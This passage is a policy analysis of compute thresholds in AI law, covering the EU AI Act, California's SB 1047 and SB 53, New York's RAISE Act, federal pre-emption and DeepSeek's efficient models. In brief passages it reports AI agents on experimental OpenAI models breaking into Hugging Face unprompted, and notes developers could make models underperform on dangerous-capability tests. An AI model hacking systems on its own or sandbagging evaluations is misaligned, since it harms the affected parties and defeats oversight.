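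Their median forecast is 165 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. This could be too high for the EU, because it includes models offered only elsewhere and video models that may not count as general-purpose. But their database omits many smaller models, and they did not count companies that modify someone else's model, so the forecast could also be too low.

They also considered a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. The table compares this with fixed thresholds. The middle column covers only the 25 models on Epoch AI's list that have a numerical estimate.

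| Threshold | Models above it in mid-2025 | Median forecast by Kumar and Manning (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 25 | 165 in total by the end of 2028 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ operations | 2 | 81 in total by the end of 2028 (45–148) |
| A tenth of the largest run | 6 | 14–16 new models a year (6–35) |

A moving threshold fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities much better than a fixed one, and a regulator could plan its staffing around 15 new models a year. However, it relies on the assumption that a model becomes less of a concern when someone trains a bigger one. That is plausible for the risk that a model will do something nobody has seen before, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous after a competitor trains a larger one, unless defences have improved. Developers would also need to know the size of their rivals' training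 runs, which rivals tend to keep secret.

### Costs and delayed launches

Reliable figures for the cost of complying with Article 55 are scarce, but a rough calculation shows that it is proportionally largest for models near the threshold. Suppose the duties take ten people at $250,000 each, or $2.5 million a year. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, computation for a model at 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million, so the duties would add more than a third to that cost, compared with less than half a percent for a model at 10²⁷ operations.

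Cheaper chips make this worse for small developers, because fewer startups stay below a fixed threshold each year. At the rate of improvement that Heim and Koessler report, a training run at the threshold would cost a little over $3 million by late 2026, not much more than the compliance staff. Salaries, data and failed experiments add a great deal to the cost of a model, so compliance staff are a smaller share of the total than this comparison suggests.

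For the largest companies, the extra cost is probably much smaller than $2.5 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had their own safety frameworks and tested models for dangerous capabilities before the duties began in August 2025. The law requires them to do this consistently and report it, which costs less than building these practices from nothing.

Critics also blame EU rules for delayed launches, such as those in the research Smith cited, but several of the best-known delays involved data-protection or competition law rather than the presumption of systemic risk. Google postponed its Bard chatbot in the EU in 2023 after the Irish data-protection regulator asked for more information. In 2024 Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant after the same regulator objected to its plan to train on users' posts. Apple held back AI features that year and blamed the Digital Markets Act,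 a competition law.

All three delays predate the Article 55 duties, so those duties can't have caused them directly, though companies may have been wary of rules they knew were coming. A fair test would compare launches before and after August 2025 and separate models above the threshold from those below it. If the duties cause delays, the gap between US and EU launch dates should have widened mainly for the larger models.

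### Whether to raise the threshold

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It can do this by *delegated act*, the same shortened procedure used to add uses to Annex III. Carey expected the Commission to use this power often, but the threshold was still 10²⁵ on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, and appears not to have changed since.

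In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause to both the Act's model rules and its high-risk rules. That November, France and Germany called for a one-year delay to the high-risk rules. The Digital Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules by more than a year but did not change the compute threshold.

Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would remove many likely false positives, but only temporarily. Epoch AI forecast about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, roughly as many as exceeded 10²⁵ in mid-2025, so the change would offset about eighteen months of growth in the number of models covered. By the start of 2030, the median forecast is more than 200 models above 10²⁶, with about 60 in a conservative scenario and over 500 in an aggressive one. The Commission would have to keep raising the threshold, and each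 increase would exempt models from the presumption without anyone having shown that their risks were low.

The recital calls for benchmarks and other indicators of capability to supplement the threshold, so the Commission could keep 10²⁵ as the point at which developers notify it and impose the full duties only if a model also does well on tests of dangerous abilities or used far more compute. If notification cost about as much as reporting under the American order, $67,000 per model, 165 models would cost $11 million. The full duties for the same models would cost over $400 million a year at $2.5 million each. Developers would have a reason to make their models do badly on the tests, so the AI Office would need to run some of them itself.

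Even without a delegated act, the Commission could reduce false positives by accepting rebuttals more readily as the most advanced models improve. The guidelines allow this, because officials compare each model with the most advanced ones at the time and consider how far it exceeds the threshold. But only companies that submit rebuttals would benefit, and smaller ones may not think it worth the legal fees. Allowing providers of ageing models to ask for a reassessment would help too, and it is hard to see why the Act reserves that right for providers of designated models.

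### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office worked with companies informally and could not fine them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A startup above the threshold could in theory be fined more than its annual revenue.

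The lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative and says the AI Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

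Officials don't have to rely entirely on what companies tell them. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, describes new channels for complaints from the public, companies that build on a model, and whistleblowers. It also quotes Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's work on the Act. He complained that the EU learned from a company blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems during a test in July, and he wants the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

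It may not have enough staff to do so. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. That is about one person for each of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, but only one for every four or five models if the forecast of 165 is right. The EU has stronger legal powers than Britain's AI Security Institute, but a much smaller team.

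Providers do most of the assessment, so the 36 only need to check the reports that look wrong and test the models that could do the most damage. A threshold that covers dozens of outdated models makes these reports and models harder to find, so false positives can cause the 36 to miss serious risks.

### Acting without knowing the risk

Carey mainly objects that the term "systemic risk" stands in for uncertainty about what these models might do. In finance, it describes the failure of one institution bringing down others, a known process that economists can study in the crisis of 2008. The AI Act uses it for harms as different as damage to infrastructure and the erosion of democracy. Carey argues that legislators didn't know which of these would occur, and that the threshold makes them appear to have decided when they left the decision to others.

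He uses the EU's rules on fishing nets to illustrate the danger of putting uncertain science into law. Regulators set the mesh size so that small fish could escape and maintain the stock. Scientists later questioned this, because taking the large fish leaves the smaller ones to breed and may weaken the stock over time. A compute threshold could go wrong in a similar way if developers found they could make models more capable by using less compute to train them and more to run them.

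Carey also objects that companies helped to shape the Code of Practice and then assess their own models under it, so they may favour risks that engineers can measure. He notes that drafts of the code moved fundamental rights from the risks that companies must consider to a list of optional ones. Another complaint is that the law applies the category of systemic risk to models, while most of the products built on them are subject to only light duties unless they fall into a high-risk category.

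The criticism of the wording is fair, since developers can't tell from the definition which harms to look for. The code fixes much of this problem by naming four risks, although that supports Carey's point that legislators left the choice to others. His objection to self-assessment was stronger when he published it in August 2025, a year before the Commission could evaluate models itself. With 36 people, the Commission can evaluate only a few models.

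Carey doesn't conclude that governments should leave these models unregulated, and uncertainty about the risks is a poor reason to do so. Unless the law requires disclosure, developers can keep bad test results to themselves. Governments that wait until the risks are clear might not act until after the first disaster. Some harms would be impossible to reverse, such as the release of an open-weight model that helps people make biological weapons.

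The strength of this argument depends on how many models the threshold covers. At $2.5 million each, the duties for 33 models cost about $83 million a year. If the worst outcome would do $100 billion of damage, that spending is justified if the duties reduce the annual chance of that outcome by at least about 1 in 1,200. For 165 models, the reduction would have to be at least about 1 in 240. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well, but the extra 132 models would need to include some dangerous ones to justify the additional $330 million.

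## California's vetoed SB 1047 and the law that followed

In late August 2024, four weeks after the EU's AI Act entered into force, California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill set a compute threshold ten times the EU's and would have let the state sue developers over disasters their models helped cause. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it did not account for where people would use a model. A year later he signed a law with the same compute threshold and much lighter duties.

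### Whom SB 1047 covered

State Senator Scott Wiener's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws, covered a model if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations and the computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) if this took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

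A model had to exceed both numbers, and the dollar amount would have mattered more each year. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million, so the bill would have applied only from about 1.4 × 10²⁶. If the amount of computation a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.1 years, then by 2028 a developer could use

$$1.4 \times 10^{26} \times 2^{4/2.1} \approx 5 \times 10^{26}$$

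operations before spending $100 million. The effective threshold would have risen by itself and kept most startups out, whereas the EU's number covers more of them as chips get cheaper.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports a common criticism that the bill could not incorporate other measures as the technology developed, and might cover routine work while missing smaller, more efficient models. The dollar threshold largely addresses the concern about routine work, but it makes the other problem worse, because it would have risen while better training methods made models below it more capable. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the dollar threshold could change only with inflation.

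### Duties and liability

The bill dealt with *critical harms*, which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused either by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

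Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, and be able to shut down the training and every copy the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to write a safety protocol with a testing procedure, publish a redacted version, and put senior staff in charge of following the protocol.

Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It then had to take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. The developer also had to get an outside audit every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

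As in the EU, the threshold would therefore have led to an individual assessment, and a developer whose tests found nothing dangerous would have needed few safeguards.

The attorney general could have sued if a developer broke these rules and someone suffered harm or faced an imminent threat. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, in addition to any damages. If attackers had used a model whose training compute cost $200 million to do $600 million of damage to a power grid, the attorney general would have had to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and could then have sought a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could readily find elsewhere, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to.

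### Newsom's veto message

Newsom (2024) frames the debate as a choice between setting a threshold based on cost and computation and evaluating a system's actual risks regardless of those factors. He gives two arguments for the second approach, which is the case-by-case view.

In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He wrote that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions "so long as a large system deploys ...". The law firm Pillsbury likewise objected that the bill covered all large models regardless of their potential for harm.

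Newsom's objection is wrong about who would have had duties under SB 1047. If an insurer used a covered model to sort customers' emails, the bill would have placed no duties on the insurer and no extra duties on the model's developer. The developer's duties would have arisen once per model, because of what anyone might do with it. Newsom's argument would be stronger for a large model that a company sold only for sorting emails and kept under tight control, but developers don't sell general-purpose models that way.

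He also warns that smaller, specialised models may prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. His claim about smaller models is plausible, because protein models cost far less to train than the bill's dollar threshold, and some might help to design a pathogen.

But the argument supports a better filter rather than assessment by use. A protein model in a university laboratory makes no critical decisions about people and may use no sensitive data, so the rules Newsom seems to prefer would miss it as well. A regulator could catch it with a lower threshold for biology, a rule about pathogen data or a test of what the model can do. All three concern the model rather than its deployment. They would also bring more developers under the law, which is hard to reconcile with his complaint that the bill was already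 too broad.

Elsewhere in the message he asks for rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", which again concerns models. He agrees with Wiener that California can't wait for a catastrophe before acting. In a line-by-line response to the veto message, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, argued that it mostly required companies to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. That understates the bill, which also prohibited some releases, but he is right that the message says little about companies' duties.

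### Whether safety is a property of a model

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning research team, also opposed the bill. He argued in his newsletter in June 2024 that it regulated a technology when it should have regulated applications. He compared AI models to electric motors, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor makers were liable for every harmful use, he wrote, they would either stop making motors or make them too small to be useful.

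The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the underlying argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that whether an output is harmful depends on context that the model doesn't have. Someone who asks for a persuasive email to a company's staff may work in marketing or may be planning to steal passwords. The text can be identical in both cases, and the harm comes from the link that the sender adds. Refusing all such requests would make a model useless, but accepting them would help some criminals. They conclude that the main defences should be outside the model, for example in email filters and web browsers.

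This argument is convincing for most everyday harms. It is also a good reason to doubt any certificate that a model is "safe", because a developer can't test every setting in which people will use it.

Supporters of the bill had two good replies. First, some harms have no deployer whom a regulator could hold responsible. A regulator can require an impact assessment from a bank that uses AI to reject loan applications, but a criminal who downloads an open-weight model to attack a hospital won't comply. The same problem arises if someone steals a model, or if it causes harm inside the company that built it before any customer has it. Second, only the developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can test a model before its release, and nobody can recall the weights once they are public.

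Ng's analogy also overlooks the limits on liability. His letter criticised an earlier version of the bill, and the final one required reasonable care rather than perfect safety. Governments already control the sale of some general-purpose goods, such as ammonium nitrate, which farmers use as fertiliser and terrorists use in bombs, because sellers can't easily tell a farmer from a bomber and the police may arrive too late. A language model resembles ammonium nitrate more than an electric motor if it substantially helps a malicious user do something catastrophic.

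The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The ability to find unknown software flaws is largely a property of a model, even if safety is not, and a developer can test for it. Narayanan and Kapoor see a use for such tests, since they want red-teaming to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They would use the warning mainly to prepare defences elsewhere, whereas under SB 1047 the developer's freedom to release the model would also have depended on it. Their approach works only if someone is able to prepare those defences and has time to do so. Email companies can improve their filters within weeks, but hospitals take years to replace old computers.

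### The claimed costs

OpenAI opposed the bill, saying it would stifle innovation and push talent out of California, according to the law firm Linklaters. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose startup World Labs had raised $230 million, wrote that it would harm American innovation, according to Fortune (2024).

The claim that the bill would burden startups directly had little support. Mowshowitz points out in *Guide to SB 1047* that developers below the dollar thresholds had essentially no duties beyond some whistleblower protections, and that only a new law could lower those thresholds. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page from the campaign for the bill, says the leading developers already did similar tests. If compliance had cost $2.5 million a year, the figure assumed above for the EU's duties, it would have added 2.5% to the cost of a $100 million training run.

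The threat that companies would leave was weak too. The bill would have applied to developers that offered their models in California, wherever they were based, so moving to Texas would not have exempted them unless they also gave up Californian customers.

The indirect harm to startups deserved more attention, because many of them build products on open-weight models from large companies such as Meta and would suffer if those companies stopped releasing weights. Some critics said the shutdown requirement made open release impossible, because a developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers. Legislators responded in the final text by limiting the requirement to copies the developer controls.

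The duty of care was a more serious problem for open-weight developers. Anyone can remove an open model's safeguards through fine-tuning, often cheaply, and the protocol had to address this. A developer could still release a model if it could reasonably conclude that modified copies would not pose an unreasonable risk. This would have been very hard to show for a model that could help with a biological weapon, but supporters would count that as a benefit because the bill was meant to prevent such releases. The drafting was also muddled. Read literally, the definition of a "derivative" left out copies that others had fine-tuned for less than $10 million, so developers couldn't easily tell how far their responsibility for those copies went.

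None of these harms was imminent. The largest open-weight model at the time, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, too few for the bill to cover it. Opponents were predicting how a few rich companies would behave a year or two later, and they did not estimate how many releases the bill would stop.

### Four kinds of threshold

After the veto, Newsom asked Li, who had opposed the bill, and two other academics to lead the work that became the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. In it, Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold to suit the purpose of each rule, rather than regulating uses alone, and divide the possible thresholds into four kinds.

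| What the threshold measures | Example | When it becomes known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Before training | Small companies can build powerful models |
| The cost of development | Training compute | Before training | A weak guide to risk that dates quickly |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | After training | People disagree about which tests to trust |
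| The impact | Number of commercial users | After release | Developers of open-weight models may not know it |

Lawmakers who want to protect startups should exempt small businesses. Those who want to prevent misuse should use tests for the relevant abilities, and those who fear widespread disruption should count users. SB 1047 aimed to prevent misuse and accidents but set its threshold by development cost, so by this standard the threshold was a proxy that needed a second step.

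Bommasani and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, partly because it doesn't reflect how developers distribute a model or how people adopt it. They also want officials to be able to update the compute threshold and to replace compute with another measure. They are even more wary of ordinary measures of company size. Leading AI developers, such as China's DeepSeek, can have few employees, while a large retailer that is just trying out AI would exceed almost any general limit on size.

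### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It applies to *frontier developers*, who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the total includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a developer can't avoid the law by moving compute out of the initial run.

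The heaviest duties apply only to *large frontier developers*, which also have annual revenue above $500 million. An earlier version set this threshold at $100 million to avoid overburdening startups, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Revenue measures company size, which is the kind of measure the California Report warned about. Combining it with a measure of the model solves only part of the problem. A retailer with billions in revenue is exempt unless it also trains an enormous model, but a company with a powerful model and little revenue still avoids the main duties.

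A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

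The law dropped much of SB 1047, including the safety procedures before training, the annual audits, the shutdown capability and the penalties based on the cost of computing, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe. That is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company in the upper tier.

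New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan describe California and New York as the first states to require transparency and accountability from developers of frontier models. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law.

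| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Company size | No test | Main duties above $500 million in revenue | Main duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
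| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Like SB 1047, SB 53 does not take high-risk settings into account. Newsom had criticised the threshold in SB 1047, but he accepted it when it triggered duties to publish and report instead of liability for disasters. His decision to sign is therefore less consistent with his veto message than with Heim and Koessler's principle that a crude proxy should carry light duties.

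The lighter duties also weaken a criticism that Brookings reports, that companies may stay just below the thresholds to avoid a "regulatory cliff". A company that limited its training compute would have a worse model, and few companies would turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety framework. Companies would have had a stronger reason to stay below SB 1047's threshold, because crossing it would have exposed them to liability.

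SB 53 is less flexible than the bill Newsom vetoed. A later analysis by the same Assembly committee explains that legislators removed a provision that let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. The state's technology department reviews the definitions each year but can only recommend changes to the legislature. The California Report had asked for a way to change the measures themselves, but in practice changing them now takes a new law.

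### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined OpenAI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed a different target for regulation in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), the companies that develop the most advanced AI. They suggested that the rules apply to companies that spend above a set amount on AI research and development, perhaps $1 billion a year.

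They argue that a model is the wrong unit to regulate. A company may train dozens of models, combine them, and keep improving them after release, so lawmakers struggle to define where one model ends and another begins. Many of the risks also come from how a company behaves, such as protecting its weights poorly, ignoring warnings from staff, or giving an unreleased model too much access to the company's computers. Regulators already supervise banks and insurers as whole institutions for similar reasons. Rules triggered by a company's spending would also exempt small companies that fine-tune a very large model.

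Brundage and colleagues, including Ball and Ramakrishnan, similarly want auditors to examine a company's computers, security and decision-making as well as its models, because a model can cause harm without ever leaving the company.

SB 53's revenue test is a partial solution, but revenue is a poor substitute for research spending. Safe Superintelligence, a startup led by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product. A company like that could train a model as powerful as OpenAI's and stay out of the upper tier because it sells nothing. A spending trigger would cover it once its research budget reached the threshold.

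A spending trigger misses a lean company that learns from its rivals' published methods, and accountants have some freedom over what to count as AI research. It also doesn't cover people who modify open-weight models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger is best suited to risks that arise inside large laboratories, where the case for assessing each use is weakest because there may be no outside user. Lawmakers could add a compute threshold to catch unusually large models from other developers, but they would again face the difficulty of defining a model.

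### Compliance in the first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and California appears not to have fined anyone under it. In September the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI may have broken the law with its latest releases. The group says OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

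The allegation shows a weakness of laws that enforce companies' own promises. OpenAI is open to this complaint because it made a specific commitment, and a rival with a vaguer framework would have less to breach. If California punishes broken promises without setting a minimum standard for them, companies have a reason to promise less.

A more serious gap appeared in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. SB 53 did not cover the attack, and *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener considers that a mistake. The gap probably came from the law's definition of a critical incident rather than its threshold. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. SB 1047 would have counted a model that acted on its own, without a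 user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. It would arguably have required OpenAI to report the attack within 72 hours.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes. The complaint accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could endanger the public, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). General laws like these let a court judge one company's conduct in one incident without applying any threshold,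 but only after the damage has occurred.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, defends the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later rules, with companies disclosing what they know and officials checking it. The study lists basic choices still open, including which companies to cover and how much detail to require in their frameworks. It also says the state needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

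Illinois's 2026 law requires large developers to hire independent auditors, which neither California nor New York does (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). An auditor can check whether a company follows its framework, which would help with disputes like the one over OpenAI's missing assessments.

On 7 December Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker presented a new bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It would add transparency requirements and restrict some uses of computing resources, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. The restrictions would limit compute itself instead of using it to decide which models deserve attention.

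### Federal pre-emption

Congress can *pre-empt* (override) state laws with federal law. As of early December 2026, it has not done so for frontier AI, and the state laws stand.

President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and KPMG (2026) warns that some may still face such challenges. The privacy group EPIC has since contested every federal attempt to pre-empt state AI laws and argues that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC is right about the order, because a president can't repeal a state statute, but agencies can sometimes override state law if Congress has given them the authority.

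Two proposals in Congress would change this. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft targets state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). It has not been formally introduced. If passed, it would threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act but probably spare laws on how AI is used, such as Colorado's rules for hiring and lending.

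In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would replace the patchwork with national rules. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says its duties vary with developer size and include independent audits, so it draws on both the revenue test and the Illinois law. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins on 3 January. Democrats will then control both chambers, which could lead to a federal standard but won't by itself end the patchwork, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith and colleagues, 2026).

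The usual argument for pre-emption is that companies can't comply with fifty different laws. That argument has limited force so far because the California, New York and Illinois laws share nearly identical definitions and requirements, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI has endorsed this convergence as "reverse federalism", in which states create a national standard. A developer can write one framework for all three states and add an audit for Illinois. The argument will get stronger if California later restricts how companies use their computers, since a developer can't easily run its research differently for California.

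## DeepSeek and reasoning models: strong capability below the threshold

The compute thresholds in the EU, California and New York rest on the assumption that only a very large training run can produce one of the world's most capable models. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that rivalled several models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, although DeepSeek had used only about a third of that number to train it. A month later it released R1, which it had trained to reason in steps. DeepSeek published the weights of both.

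### How much compute DeepSeek used

V3 is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, and only those add to the compute. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, reports that DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual approximation of six operations per active parameter per token gives

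$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}.$$

An estimate from chip count and training time is consistent with this. According to the same review, DeepSeek used 2,048 NVIDIA H800 chips for 55 days. Each chip is rated at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so at full speed they would have performed 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations in total. The two estimates agree if the chips ran at about a third of full speed, which is ordinary for a large training run.

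### V3 and R1 at release

DeepSeek compared V3 with three leading models of the time. The table gives scores in per cent, with Epoch AI's compute estimates for the other three models.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 75.9 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 78.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1 | 51.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
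| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 39.2 | 23.3 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0 | 24.5 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |

Only the comparison with Meta's Llama is really informative. Llama's compute is well established, and V3 outscored Llama on all four tests with less than a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI inferred the compute of GPT-4o and Claude from their test scores, so comparing their scores with those estimates is partly circular.

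An independent index rates V3 less favorably. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it level with Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had released almost ten months earlier. But Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3 Opus took about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is also above the EU's threshold.

R1 shows how much a small amount of extra training can improve a model. DeepSeek used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company reports that this raised an experimental version, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on the same mathematics competition. The additional training for R1-Zero and R1 together took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5% of what V3 needed. *LLMs4All* puts R1's reasoning on a par with that of OpenAI's o1, which Epoch AI believes, without much certainty, was above the EU's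 threshold.

R1-Zero's improvement was uneven. DeepSeek had trained it on problems with checkable answers, and it remained limited at writing and general questions. The improvement would still matter to a regulator worried about software attacks, because a program can also check whether code works, so the same kind of training could improve coding.

### Open-weight models in 2026

Like V3, other models below the EU's threshold have shown strong capability. Epoch AI also publishes a capabilities index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The table uses this index to compare three recent open-weight models below the threshold with four closed models above it.

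| Model | Release | Training compute | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |

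The scores are uncertain by several points, so they don't distinguish K2.5 from Grok 4. If the compute estimates are right, xAI used 86 times as much compute to train Grok 4 as Moonshot, a Chinese startup, used for K2.5. Even if the Grok figure is ten times too high, xAI used more than eight times as much. However, Grok 4 was six months old when K2.5 came out, and better closed models were available. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average.

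DeepSeek's next generation came even closer to the EU's threshold. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large version, V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, which works out at 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations for initial training, 3% short of the threshold. DeepSeek then trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding and combined them into one model. The Commission counts this kind of later training, and R1's took about 5% of V3's chip time, so V4-Pro's total is probably above the threshold.

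The smaller V4-Flash is clearly below the threshold, at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek says that, given enough time to reason, it performs comparably to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tasks, though it knows less and does worse on the most complex agent tasks. Its successor, released in September, used at most 16 billion active parameters and 45 trillion tokens, or no more than 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The company reports that this model matches leading closed models on standard agent tests but still trails them on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge. That gap matters for risk because someone trying to build a biological weapon would want expert scientific knowledge from a model.

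The most capable open-weight models, though, probably now exceed the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would cross the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens, half of what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that K3 scored 57.1 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 59.9 for the leader, Claude Fable 5, and 51.1 for the next open-weight model. Moonshot has since released K3.1 Pro, the largest open model by parameters according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026).

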